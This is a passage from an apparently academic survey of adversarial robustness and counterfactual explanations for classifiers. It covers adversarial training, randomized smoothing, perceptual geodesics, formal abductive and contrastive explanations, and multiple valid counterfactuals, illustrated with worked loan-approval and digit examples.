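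Superposition isn't necessary for adversarial vulnerability either, and Stevinson and colleagues claim only that it is sufficient. They inserted a narrow layer before the output of CIFAR-10 image classifiers. When this layer had 2 dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With 10 dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. Ordinary networks have hundreds of dimensions at that point, so overlap between classes probably explains little there unless training has compressed them. Features in earlier layers may still interfere. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise treats the claim that superposition is a primary cause as a proposal. The accounts are compatible, and different networks probably fail for different reasons.

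### Training against the worst case

Whatever the cause, the usual remedy is adversarial training. It minimises the loss on the worst version of each record instead of on the record as it stands:

minimise over θ the sum over all records of [ the largest ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) for any change δ no larger than ε ]

The program alternates between the two parts. It holds the parameters fixed and runs an attack on each training image to find a δ that gives a high loss. Then it holds those changes fixed and updates the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images. The attack may miss the worst case, so a low training loss doesn't prove robustness.

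In the digit example, a straight-line change of size 0.5 can lower the score by 0.5 times the length of the weight vector. For the 9 at (1, 0), the worst-case score is 1 − 0.5 × √101, or about −4.02, and the hinge loss is 5.02. Setting the corner pixel's weight to 0 raises the worst-case score to 0.5 and lowers the loss to 0.5. Ordinary training leaves the weight unchanged because the loss on the unaltered image is 0 either way, while adversarial training removes it to reduce the worst-case loss.

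Ganz and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in several ways. The table gives the percentage of test images each version classified correctly.

| Training | Unaltered images | Attack with straight-line size 0.5 | Attack changing each value by up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, straight-line changes | 86.8 | 60.8 | 19.6 |
| Adversarial, largest single change | 82.5 | 56.6 | 37.6 |
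| Gradients aligned with a diffusion model, no attacks | 78.6 | 55.4 | 24.0 |

Adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by 7 to 11 percentage points, and each version was best at resisting the changes it was trained on. Larger networks do better. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% accuracy against the 8/255 attack. They also estimated that people would classify only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because some of the changes alter what the picture shows. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues still judged networks to be far less robust than human vision. They found that even in the most robust networks, the set of images assigned to a class had far too many dimensions.

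Randomized smoothing makes a classifier robust by a different method. It adds random noise to the input many times and averages the scores. In return for the extra computation, it gives a guaranteed radius:

radius = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Here σ is the size of the noise, p₁ and p₂ are the averaged scores of the top two classes, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and scores of 0.8 and 0.1, the radius is 0.53, so no counterfactual for the smoothed classifier can be nearer than that. The program estimates the averages from samples, so the guarantee holds with high probability. More noise makes the classifier more robust but less accurate.

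### Changes that people can recognise

If you repeatedly follow the gradient to raise an ordinary network's score for a target class, a photograph turns into a grainy version of itself. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues found in 2019 that the same procedure on an adversarially trained network produces images that resemble the target class, a property called perceptually aligned gradients. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found it in a smoothed network too, which suggests that it comes from robustness rather than from adversarial training in particular. When the smoothing used a lot of noise, the procedure tended to draw one coherent object, and when it used little, the procedure scattered parts of the object over the image. Even the better images often lacked overall coherence. One solar dish, for example, was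 made of several overlapping dishes.

These images are well past the point where the predicted class changes, so they are not nearest counterfactuals. Kaur and colleagues allowed a straight-line change of 40, which is a typical change of about a tenth of the full range in each of the 150,528 numbers that make up a standard image. The results show the direction in which a robust network's score for the new class rises. A minimal counterfactual takes only a short step in that direction, so it may contain no more than a faint trace of the new class.

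In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) explain the alignment through off-manifold robustness, which means that a classifier's output changes less when noise moves an input off the data manifold than when noise moves it along the manifold. They prove that, for very small noise, the share of the output's response due to off-manifold noise equals the share of the squared gradient that points off the manifold. In the digit example, the data lie along the *u* axis and the gradient is (1, −10), so the off-manifold share is 100/101, or 99%. If robust training shrank the weight on the corner pixel to −0.1, the share would drop to 1%, and following the gradient would redraw the stroke.

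Robust training penalises sensitivity in all directions equally, but Srinivas and colleagues argue that the classifier needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell the classes apart and would lose accuracy without it. Sensitivity off the manifold disappears first because removing it doesn't reduce accuracy. They also make the narrower claim that an ideal classifier's gradient should highlight only the parts of the image that bear on the class, such as the bird and not the branch behind it. When they added an irrelevant letter A to digit images, a robust network's sensitivity to noise on the letter, relative to noise on the digit, was much lower than an ordinary network's.

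On CIFAR-10, Srinivas and colleagues measured how closely networks' gradients matched those of a diffusion model, a generator that learns to turn noise into realistic images. As training put more weight on robustness, sensitivity off the manifold fell first, and the match improved with little loss of accuracy. Beyond some point, sensitivity along the manifold fell too, and both accuracy and the match declined. So the most robust classifier doesn't necessarily give the best examples. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training produces off-manifold robustness, and that the diffusion model is only a stand-in for the ideal classifier.

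Ganz and colleagues tested the converse, whether meaningful gradients make a network robust. They added a term to the training loss that rewards gradients for pointing in chosen directions, without training on attacked images. In the simplest versions, the chosen direction led towards a real image of the target class or the class average. The most principled version took the direction from a diffusion model, and the last row of the table gives its result. Robust accuracy rose from 0 to 55% against straight-line attacks, not far below adversarial training, and giving the new term more weight increased both alignment and robustness. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the method was more accurate than adversarial training by nearly 20 percentage points on both ordinary and attacked images.

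This is good evidence that alignment contributes to robustness, although the extra term probably does more than align gradients. On another type of network, a vision transformer, the term raised ordinary accuracy from 80.5% to 85.8%. Ganz and colleagues attribute this gain to a general regularising effect on a model too flexible for a small dataset.

### Counterfactuals along perceptual geodesics

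Most classifiers that people want explained have not been adversarially trained. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) leaves the classifier unchanged and uses a separate, adversarially trained network to measure distance. Two images count as close if they produce similar activity in several of that network's layers. An invisible change that would fool an ordinary network barely affects this activity, so it is no longer an easy way to reach the target class.

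A geodesic is the shortest path between two points in a curved space. The method encodes the original image and a real image of the target class as latent codes of an image generator, and places a row of intermediate images between them. It then adjusts the intermediate images to minimise an energy:

E = (T/2) × sum over steps and layers of w × ‖h(next image) − h(this image)‖²

Here *T* is the number of steps, *h* is a layer's activity and *w* corrects for the layer's size. Squaring the step lengths penalises jumps. Ignoring the factor in front, ten steps of length 1 give a total of 10, while one step of length 10 and nine of length 0 give 100. In the second phase, the method lets the far end of the path move and adds the classifier's loss on it, with a weight that grows over time. At intervals, it moves the end to the nearest image on the path that the classifier already puts in the target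 class. The path shortens, and its end becomes the counterfactual.

Zaher and colleagues tested the method on animals, faces and plant leaves, using ordinary classifiers. They compared it with four others that also search a generator's latent space but measure distance differently. The table gives the results for animals.

| Method | Changed the class | Straight-line pixel distance | Unrealism, by a robust network | Semantic margin |
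|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE, penalises pixel distance | 98% | 0.73 | 50.1 | −0.48 |
| VSGD, no distance term | 92% | 1.49 | 46.7 | −0.14 |
| RSGD, adjusts steps to pixel geometry | 96% | 1.32 | 37.8 | 0.03 |
| RSGD-C, adjusts steps to the classifier's features | 94% | 1.45 | 28.3 | 0.05 |
| Perceptual geodesics | 95% | 1.14 | 9.1 | 0.74 |

The semantic margin is positive when a counterfactual is closer, in a robust network's features, to real images of the target class than to images of other classes. REVISE changed the class most often and stayed closest to the original image in pixels, but its counterfactuals had the worst margin, so most of them were probably adversarial. Geodesics changed the class slightly less often but gave much more realistic images. The choice of starting image had little effect. When cats were turned into dogs from 15 different target images, the counterfactuals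 differed from one another only about a fifth as much as random dog pictures do. Each counterfactual took 3.4 minutes to compute on a high-end processor.

The size of the advantage is less certain. The method computes its distance with a robust network, and the measures that favour it most also rely on robust networks. The evaluation used a different robust network, but the two probably have similar biases. The paper also reports a semantic margin of 0.74 in its main comparison and 0.42 in a later one for what appears to be the same default set-up, though both figures are far above the rivals'.

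### Longer routes for applicants

A larger radius means that a refused loan applicant must change more to be approved. Suppose the bank wants the refusal at (3, 2) to hold against any change smaller than 2, and moves its line from 3*a* + 4*b* = 25 to 3*a* + 4*b* = 27. The nearest approved point moves from (3.96, 3.28) to (4.2, 3.6), so the applicant needs another £2,400 of income and £3,200 of savings to reach it. An approved applicant at (4, 4) is now 0.2 from a refusal instead of 0.6. Moving a straight boundary away from one group brings it closer to the other, but training can move a wrinkled boundary away from both by smoothing out its folds.

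In *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations* (2023), Satyapriya Krishna, Chirag Agarwal and Himabindu Lakkaraju found on several real datasets that recourse required considerably larger changes when models were adversarially trained. The changes recommended by standard methods were also less likely to lead to approval, likely because a search with a limited number of steps more often stops before it reaches the boundary.

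Whether the extra distance is a loss depends on which change no longer leads to approval. If the nearest approval under the old model required two more pets, the applicant loses a possible loan, but no real improvement in the ability to repay is blocked. If it required a modest rise in savings that really would have made repayment likely, the applicant is worse off under the new model because of a radius somebody chose in advance. A bank that adopts adversarial training should therefore check the effect on people near the boundary, which average accuracy won't show.

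### Whose boundary a readable example describes

A readable counterfactual from a robust model may reveal little about the ordinary model that made the decision. In the digit example, the robust classifier's nearest counterfactual is (0, 0). This point is also a valid counterfactual for the ordinary classifier, because it lies on that classifier's boundary too, but it is ten times as far away as the nearest one and does not show that a grey corner would have been enough. For a bank or a postal service that still uses the ordinary classifier, that may be the most important fact. Replacing the ordinary classifier with the robust one removes the mismatch but reduces accuracy, as already described.

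Perceptual geodesics avoid part of the problem, because the method checks the final image with the ordinary classifier, which usually assigns it to the target class. But the generator determines which images are possible, and the robust network determines which count as close. The path also starts from a real image of the target class, which any accurate classifier would label correctly. Zaher and colleagues obtained plausible images of animals for two other types of classifier and regard this as a strength, but we would expect the same result if the generator and the robust network determined most of the image. A more revealing test would use two classifiers known to rely on different features, for example by training one to depend on the background, and check whether their counterfactuals differ accordingly.

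Elliott and colleagues show that class-altering changes can carry some meaning even without a robust model or generator. They search for a small change that alters an ordinary classifier's predicted class, but penalise changes to the activity of its intermediate layers. The resulting changes are still invisible, so the paper shows their size as a heat map, which concentrates on the object instead of spreading over the image. On 2,000 photographs, boxes drawn around the highlighted area missed the object 43% of the time, compared with 46% without the penalty and 48% for Grad-CAM, a common heat-map method. The improvement is small, and finding the object may not explain the decision, since the classifier may be using the background.

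The penalty also steers the search away from the classifier's weak points, as the other two approaches do. The safest course for an engineer or auditor is to compute the plain nearest counterfactual as well and report both distances. If the readable change is ten times as large as the unreadable one, the classifier responds to something the readable change doesn't show.

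## Exact explanations in logic and their duality with counterexamples

A search for the nearest counterfactual returns a single input and doesn't show what the classifier does around it. If the search finds nothing, a counterfactual may still exist. Researchers in formal explainability instead translate the classifier into logical or arithmetic constraints and pass them to a solver, a program that either finds an input with a stated property or proves that none exists. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, argues that this rigour is needed because the same explanation from a popular method can apply to both an approved and a refused loan application.

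### Two definitions

Let *v* be the input and *c* the class that the classifier *f* gives it. An abductive explanation is a minimal set X of features whose present values guarantee the output:

for every x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then f(x) = c

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set Y of features that can be changed so that the output changes:

for some x: xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and f(x) ≠ c

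The first explains why the input gets this class, and the second explains why it doesn't get another. A set is "minimal" here if removing any feature from it destroys the property, so a different set with the property may be smaller. Neither definition uses distance.

*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses a classifier with three features, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if x₃ is 1 or if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and 0 otherwise. The input (1, 0, 0) gets 0. Fixing x₂ and x₃ at 0 guarantees that output whatever x₁ is. Fixing x₁ and x₂ is not enough because x₃ could become 1, and fixing x₁ and x₃ is not enough because x₂ could. So {2, 3} is the only abductive explanation. Changing x₂ alone gives (1, 1, 0), and changing x₃ alone gives (1, 0, 1), both of which get 1. Changing x₁ alone leaves the output at 0. The contrastive explanations are therefore {2}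 and {3}.

For the refused loan applicant, more income alone or more savings alone could lead to approval, so income and savings are each a contrastive explanation. The refusal is guaranteed only if both stay the same. These explanations are correct but less informative than a counterfactual, because they don't include how much more income or savings the applicant would need.

### Why each kind determines the other

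A hitting set of a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set. The only minimal hitting set of {2} and {3} is {2, 3}, and the minimal hitting sets of {2, 3} are {2} and {3}. The complete list of either kind of explanation is therefore enough to work out the other.

This duality holds for any classifier. Fixing the features in a set X guarantees the output exactly when no change to the other features can alter it. This means that no contrastive explanation lies wholly among the other features, so X contains at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. The abductive explanations are the sets X from which no feature can be dropped without losing the guarantee. Likewise, changing the features in a set Y can alter the output exactly when fixing all the other features does not guarantee it, which means that Y contains at least one feature from every abductive explanation.

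*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) derives the duality from Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosing faulty systems. The duality applies only when a switch to any other class counts as a change. If the applicant asks about one named class among several, the duality can fail, because an abductive explanation has to rule out every other class, not only the named one.

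The duality is useful in practice because a program can list both kinds of explanation together. It also means that if a contrastive explanation contains only one feature, that feature appears in every abductive explanation. The 2020 paper reports an experiment with 100 decision trees trained to tell real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. SHAP scored pixels at the edges of the image as important without showing why. Many of those pixels were contrastive explanations of size one, so changing a single edge pixel could flip the output. The generator had left some edge pixels grey, which rarely happens in real digits, and the classifier had learned to rely on this defect.

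### Explanations of a whole class

The duality above concerns one input. In 2019 Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, had proved a related result for a whole class. An absolute explanation is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the class for every input that has them. A counterexample is a minimal set of values that guarantees some other class. The paper proves that any absolute explanation and any counterexample give different values to at least one feature, because otherwise one input could match both and the classifier would have to put it in two classes.

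In the three-feature example, the absolute explanations of output 0 are "x₁ = 0 and x₃ = 0" and "x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 0". The counterexamples are "x₃ = 1" and "x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1". Each explanation conflicts with each counterexample on the value of some feature. Changing the original input to match a counterexample, and leaving its other features as they were, gives an input with another output. For (1, 0, 0), this gives (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0), the same two inputs as before. The counterexample nearest to the original gives the nearest input with another output.

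Ignatiev and colleagues showed this with a network that distinguishes 5s from 6s in black-and-white images. In an image of a 5, they let only a patch of 20 pixels vary. Fixing any one of the 20 at the right colour guaranteed the output 5, and the only counterexample reversed all 20. They call the resulting image an adversarial example, but their definition requires only that the output change, not that it be wrong.

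Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) use the same loose definition in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* to connect contrastive explanations to attacks that change few features. If a contrastive explanation has *k* features, some input that differs from the original in exactly those features gets another class. Because the explanation is minimal, changing fewer of them would not change the class. Conversely, the features that any successful attack changes contain a contrastive explanation. The size of the smallest contrastive explanation therefore gives the robustness radius when distance is the number of changed features. The one-pixel attacks described earlier are contrastive explanations of size one.

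### Using a robustness checker

The definitions so far let a feature take any value, however remote. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, add the condition that *x* lies within a distance ε of *v*. The duality still holds, and the explanations now depend on ε. For the refused applicant, with distance measured by the largest single change, they are:

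| Largest change allowed | Contrastive explanations | Abductive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Less than £11,429 | None | The empty set |
| From £11,429 to just under £20,000 | {income, savings} | {income} and {savings} |
| From £20,000 to just under £26,667 | {savings} | {savings} |
| £26,667 or more | {income} and {savings} | {income, savings} |

In the first row, the bank refuses everybody within the distance, so no feature needs fixing. The last row gives the same answer as having no distance limit. Huang and Marques-Silva write that the number of abductive explanations never decreases as the distance grows, but here it falls from two to one. They prove a weaker statement, that any set of features that permits a change at one distance also permits it at a larger one.

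The restriction matters because existing tools for checking adversarial robustness can determine whether any input within ε gets another class when these features are fixed. The algorithm starts with every feature fixed and frees them one at a time. If the checker finds a change of class, the algorithm fixes that feature again; otherwise the feature stays free. Suppose the limit is £15,000. With income free, the applicant's best score is −3.5, so income stays free. With savings free too, the best score is 2.5, so the algorithm fixes savings again, and the explanation is {savings}. Testing savings first would have given {income}.

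The method needs one query per feature, and apart from this factor, *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) describes it as being as hard as deciding robustness. If the checker runs out of time on a query, the algorithm keeps that feature fixed as a precaution. The guarantee still holds, but the set may contain features it doesn't need. Huang and Marques-Silva tested the method on 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs (units that output 0 for negative inputs and leave other inputs unchanged). Earlier exact methods had handled networks with a few tens of ReLUs.

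Images have far more features, so testing them one at a time is slow. Testing each feature independently and then freeing all those that pass would be wrong. In the loan example with a limit of £15,000, either feature can vary safely, but not both. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) solves this by adding up worst cases. Income can raise the score by at most 4.5 points and savings by at most 6. The total of 10.5 is more than the 8 points the applicant is short, so only one of them can be free. For a neural network, the program computes a linear upper limit on the score and does the same sum for hundreds of pixels at once.

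On a convolutional network for handwritten digits, this took 5.6 seconds per image and left 122 pixels fixed on average, compared with 57 seconds and 160 pixels for the leading exact method, VeriX+. On one of the four networks, the explanations were longer than VeriX+'s. All the explanations are minimal only relative to the approximation, since a more precise checker might free more pixels.

On the largest networks, timeouts can fill an explanation with pixels that haven't been shown to affect the class. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) explains how a network of about 230,000 ReLUs classified three handwritten digits. The standard procedure took four hours per image and fixed 452 of the 784 pixels on average, in every case because the checker ran out of time, not because it found a change of class. The paper's alternative keeps unresolved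 pixels free during later queries, which makes a change of class easier to find. It took 74 minutes and fixed about as many pixels, but separated 207 with a confirmed change of class from 249 that remained unresolved. In one example, the confirmed pixels traced a recognisable change to the digit.

### From one point to a region

A contrastive explanation guarantees only that at least one changed input gets a different class. Lewis's account of counterfactuals is stricter, requiring the new outcome in every closest world where the condition holds. Ignatiev and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to classifiers with a closest-world explanation, which lists every input that changes the class with the fewest changed features. For (1, 0, 0), the list reduces to "x₂ = 1 or x₃ = 1". The list can be very long, and with continuous features it can be infinite.

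They therefore propose conjunctive counterfactual explanations, which consist of three parts: a minimal set γ of features to change, an input *y* that supplies their new values, and a set δ of supporting features that must keep their old ones. The guarantee is:

for every x: if x matches y on γ and v on δ, then f(x) ≠ c

Variables outside γ and δ can take any value. In the example, one explanation is "change x₂ to 1 and keep x₁ at 1, and the output will be 1 whatever x₃ is". Another, which needs no support, is "change x₃ to 1, and the output will be 1 whatever the other variables are".

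The sets of features to change are exactly the contrastive explanations, so the new part is the region. The algorithm has two stages:

1. Start with an input in another class and all features allowed to change. For each feature in turn, ask the solver whether the class can still differ from *c* if that feature goes back to its original value. If so, restore it and record the solver's new input. The features left over form γ, and the last recorded input is *y*.
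2. Fix every feature at its value in *y*. For each feature outside γ, ask whether the class of *y* is still certain when that feature is free. If so, free it. The features that remain fixed outside γ form δ.

The second stage can skip γ. If a changed feature could be left free, the classifier would predict the new class whatever value that feature took, including its original one, so γ would not be minimal.

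An optional step between the stages moves *y* away from the boundary. This tends to enlarge the region, but in the loan example it also makes the advice harder to follow. If the applicant's savings rise to £40,000, the result lies on the boundary and income must stay fixed, so the guarantee covers a single point. If savings rise to £62,500, the bank approves the applicant on any income, including zero.

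### The 2026 experiment

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the method on 21 public datasets with 7 to 60 features each. They explained up to 200 cases per dataset, 3,755 predictions in all, for two kinds of classifier. One was an XGBoost ensemble, which adds up the scores of small decision trees, here 50 per class. The other was a neural network with two hidden layers of 16 and 8 units. They ran everything on a laptop and allowed five minutes per explanation.

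The algorithm finished every time. For the tree ensembles, it took a mean of 2.1 seconds and a median of 0.5, compared with means of 1.5 seconds for an abductive explanation and 0.8 for a contrastive one. For the networks, the mean was 0.31 seconds. Computing closest-world explanations, which was done only for the trees, ran out of time in 428 cases. When the computation finished, it listed between 1 and 17,697 closest inputs, with a median of 19.

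They also compared the method with DiCE, Wachter and colleagues' method, and Growing Spheres, each of which returns a single point. Growing Spheres samples inputs in widening shells around the original input until the class changes.

| Method | Features changed, trees | Features changed, networks | Mean seconds, trees | Mean seconds, networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive | 1.97 | 2.06 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
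| DiCE | 2.31 | 2.08 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Growing Spheres | 3.51 | 9.84 | 5.5 | 27.6 |
| Wachter | 20.59 | 20.12 | 41.1 | 4.2 |

The conjunctive explanations changed no more features than DiCE's in 87% of cases for trees and 80% for networks. They did worse on some datasets. For a network that recognises stretches of DNA, they changed 6.1 features on average, compared with 4.2 for DiCE, because a set of features from which none can be dropped is not always the smallest possible.

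Counting changed features also favours a method designed to leave no unnecessary features in the set. Wachter and colleagues' method instead minimises the sum of the changes, and Ignatiev and colleagues warn against reading the table as a general ranking. More seriously, the comparison doesn't show how much each feature changed, and an explanation that changes only income could still require an enormous rise.

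For tree ensembles, 58% of features were free on average. This includes features the ensembles ignored entirely, which are trivially free. Among the features they used, 49% were free. For networks, 17% of features were free on average, and 22% of the guarantees covered only the point *y*. The optional step raised the share of free features to 22% and reduced the share of single-point guarantees to 12%.

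Computing an abductive explanation for DiCE's point gives a region of about the same size, so a DiCE user can already get a regional guarantee in a similar amount of time. However, in 23% of cases for trees and 9% for networks, that abductive explanation left out a feature DiCE had changed, which proves that the change was unnecessary. A conjunctive explanation never includes such a change.

### Unrealistic inputs, long supports and small networks

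"For every x" includes inputs that could never occur. A guarantee that holds for all inputs still holds for the realistic ones, but the explanation can be longer than necessary, because a feature may need fixing only to exclude an impossible case. For example, if no applicant to the bank could have more than £30,000 in savings, an income of £30,000 would guarantee refusal by itself, and the explanation would not need to include savings. Including impossible inputs can also make a contrastive explanation useless, if the only inputs that change the class are impossible.

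A solver can take such limits into account if someone writes them down. This is feasible for a loan form but not for photographs, and Izza and Marques-Silva know of no clear way to restrict solvers to a distribution of realistic inputs learned from data. The distance limit helps a little by excluding distant inputs, but many images within it are still unrealistic.

The length of the explanations is a harder problem for the people who receive them. The networks' conjunctive explanations changed about 2 features but had to hold another 21 fixed, or 19 with the optional step. An applicant can't promise to keep 19 facts unchanged, and if age is one of them, the guarantee may no longer hold after their next birthday. The definition also fixes supporting features at their old values even when an improvement, such as a pay rise for the loan applicant, would do no harm. Allowing ranges instead of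 exact values would make the advice more useful. Marques-Silva describes another remedy, probabilistic explanations, which are shorter because they guarantee the output only for most inputs, though this gives up part of what distinguishes the approach.

The networks in the 2026 experiment had between 273 and 1,121 parameters, about the size of Wachter and colleagues' law-school model. De Palma and colleagues' largest network had 17.2 million, but their guarantees hold only within a small distance and many pixels remained unresolved. The results for tree ensembles are more encouraging because organisations use these models for tabular data. A bank with such a model could compute a conjunctive explanation for each refusal in seconds. Computing an exact explanation for a large image classifier is not yet feasible.

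## When one decision has many explanations

A solver can prove that an explanation is correct, but other explanations of the same decision may be correct too. Researchers call this multiplicity, or the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, traces the term's use in machine learning to Leo Breiman, who pointed out in 2001 that many different models can have similar error rates. Other authors use it for the many counterfactuals that a single model allows, which is a different problem and needs a different remedy.

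### Ties, measures and models

Several counterfactuals for one model can be equally near the original input. If distance is the number of features changed, the refused applicant can get the loan by raising either income to £56,667 or savings to £40,000, and each is one change. If a program returns only one of them, the choice is arbitrary and may depend on where the search began.

Reasonable measures of distance can also give different nearest points, as three measures did for the bank's rule. Someone on a fixed salary and someone with nothing left to save each month would want different measures, and nothing in the classifier shows which is right.

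Finally, equally accurate models can disagree. Suppose the rule 3.3*a* + 3.7*b* − 25 fits the bank's records as well as 3*a* + 4*b* − 25 does. Both refuse the applicant at (3, 2). If the applicant then increases their savings to £40,000, the original rule gives a score of 0 and approves the loan, but the alternative gives −0.3 and refuses it. Ganesh and colleagues call a group of models that perform about equally well a Rashomon set. They report that counterfactuals generated for one member often fail on others. Something as arbitrary as the random seed for training can affect which member a bank uses.

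The number of explanations can grow exponentially with the number of features. Suppose a lender checks 20 yes-or-no conditions and approves anyone who meets at least 10. An applicant who meets none can be approved by changing any 10. That gives 20!/(10! × 10!) = 184,756 minimal sets of features to change, and the resulting inputs are all equally near the original. With 10 conditions and a pass mark of 5, there would be only 252 sets. Adding two conditions and raising the pass mark by one multiplies the number by nearly four. Real classifiers can also have many explanations for one decision. The 2026 experiment on exact explanations found 17,697 closest inputs for a single prediction.

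### Showing a diverse set

One response is to show several counterfactuals that differ from one another. Running an ordinary search several times often finds nearly the same point each time, so Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, search for all *k* of them together. Their method, DiCE, uses this objective:

minimise (1/k) × Σ ℓ(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) × Σ d(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ × det(K)

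Here c₁ to cₖ are the counterfactuals, and ℓ is a hinge loss that falls to zero once a candidate is safely past the boundary, so there is no reward for going much further. The second term keeps the candidates close to the original input. The third rewards diversity through the determinant of a table K, whose entry for each pair of candidates is:

Kᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + d(cᵢ, cⱼ))

For two candidates at distance *d* from each other, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + d)². It is 0 if they coincide, 0.75 if they are 1 apart and 0.94 if they are 3 apart. The reward therefore levels off, so spreading the candidates ever further apart adds little to it. With more than two candidates, the determinant is still 0 if any two coincide.

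In the loan example, suppose the distance is the sum of the changes and the weights are those of Mothilal and colleagues, λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1. Changing only savings gives the point (3, 4), and changing only income gives (5.67, 2). The average distance of this pair from the applicant is 2.33 and its determinant is 0.97, so the last two terms of the objective add up to 0.20. If (3, 4) is instead paired with its neighbour (3.1, 3.925), the average distance falls to 2.01, but the determinant falls to 0.28 and the two terms add up to 0.73. All these points lie on the boundary, so the hinge loss is the same for both pairs. DiCE minimises the objective, so it ranks the first pair above the second.

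Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on census, loan, credit and bail data, using 500 cases from each. Nearly all its counterfactuals were valid, even at ten per case. On the bail data, most of the ten from the next best method were duplicates or invalid. On one loan dataset, DiCE's counterfactuals were up to eleven times as diverse in their numerical features as those of the other methods, but they were further from the original inputs. In one bail case, the defendant would have been granted bail either if charged with a lesser offence or if white, and a single counterfactual could have left out race.

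Later results for DiCE are more mixed. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) describes it as well suited to finance and healthcare. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020), all of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid on two credit datasets, but on hospital data the average valid share ranged from 99% down to 68%. *Simple Steps to Success* (2023) compares DiCE with a method that gives directions one step at a time. For a linear classifier of credit-card defaults, both methods always succeeded, but the total change was 35.3 for DiCE and 7.2 for the other method.

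### Showing the best trade-offs

Another response is to keep every option unless another is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. Suppose the aims are a short straight-line distance and few changed features. The nearest approved point is 1.6 away and changes two features, while raising savings alone is 2 away and changes one. Each is better on one aim, so both stay. Raising income alone also changes one feature but is 2.67 away, so it drops out.

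An applicant who expects a pay rise but can't save would have wanted that third option. If the aims were instead a small rise in income and a small rise in savings, every point on the boundary between the two single-feature options would stay in the set, leaving the applicant with infinitely many options. Someone has to choose the aims before a trade-off set can show the compromises between them.

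Artelt, Schulz and Hammer (2022), in *Why Here and Not There?*, make diversity one of the aims by counting the features that two counterfactuals both change. They explain why methods that compress data into two-dimensional maps put a point in one place rather than another. In one test, they simulated a fault in one of 29 pressure sensors in a water network, which made a reading land far from the normal ones. They computed a counterfactual for moving that reading to the position of each normal one, then added up the suggested changes for each sensor. The faulty sensor had the largest total, so the explanations were more useful together than any one would have been alone.

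### One explanation for many people

A bank with thousands of refused applicants may want a summary instead of thousands of separate sets of counterfactuals. *DECE* (2020) presents counterfactuals for a whole subgroup in an interactive visualisation. A summary can also be a rule, such as "savings of £62,500 guarantee approval on any income" in the loan example, which covers everybody the bank refuses. The applicant at (3, 2) would need another £42,500 of savings to meet this rule, although another £20,000 would be enough for approval. The rule is therefore more useful to an auditor who wants to understand the classifier than to most refused applicants.

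### Counterfactuals that hold for every good model

More options don't help an applicant whose bank replaces its model. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, look for the nearest counterfactual that is valid for all near-optimal models. These are the models whose average loss is at most ε above the minimum. Near the minimum, the loss is roughly bowl-shaped, so the parameters of these models approximately fill an ellipsoid:

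½ (θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂) ≤ ε

H is the same Hessian that appears in influence functions. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions where the loss curves steeply, because even a small change in those parameters makes the model noticeably worse. For a linear score, the lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid gives a candidate x′ is:

θ̂ · x′ − √(2ε × x′ᵀ H⁻¹ x′)

The program looks for the nearest x′ for which this lowest score reaches the threshold, so it doesn't have to test the models one by one.

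Suppose the bank's constant stays at −25 and its two weights can lie anywhere within 0.5 of (3, 4), a circle that includes the alternative rule above. The lowest score among these models for an applicant at (*a*, *b*) is 3*a* + 4*b* − 25 − 0.5√(*a*² + *b*²). If the applicant only saves more and reaches (3, 4), the lowest score is −2.5, so some of the models would refuse. The nearest point that all of them approve is about (4.26, 3.76), an income of £42,600 and savings of £37,600. It is 2.17 from the applicant's starting point, compared with 1.6 for the bank's original rule alone. Turbal and colleagues prove that this distance always grows as ε does.

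They also prove that the solution is unique for linear models and straight-line distance, so there are no ties, but a different distance measure could give a different answer. For neural networks, the ellipsoid covers only the last layer. The method treats the earlier layers as fixed, although retraining would change them too.

Turbal and colleagues therefore tested the method on groups of alternative models, made by retraining with new random seeds, adding random noise to the weights, or changing the weights adversarially. A counterfactual counted as robust only if every model in the group assigned it the desired class. The table gives the share of robust counterfactuals for neural networks on diabetes data, with the average distance in brackets.

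| Method | Retrained models | Random noise | Adversarial changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElliCE | 98% (2.15) | 99% (3.05) | 98% (3.22) |
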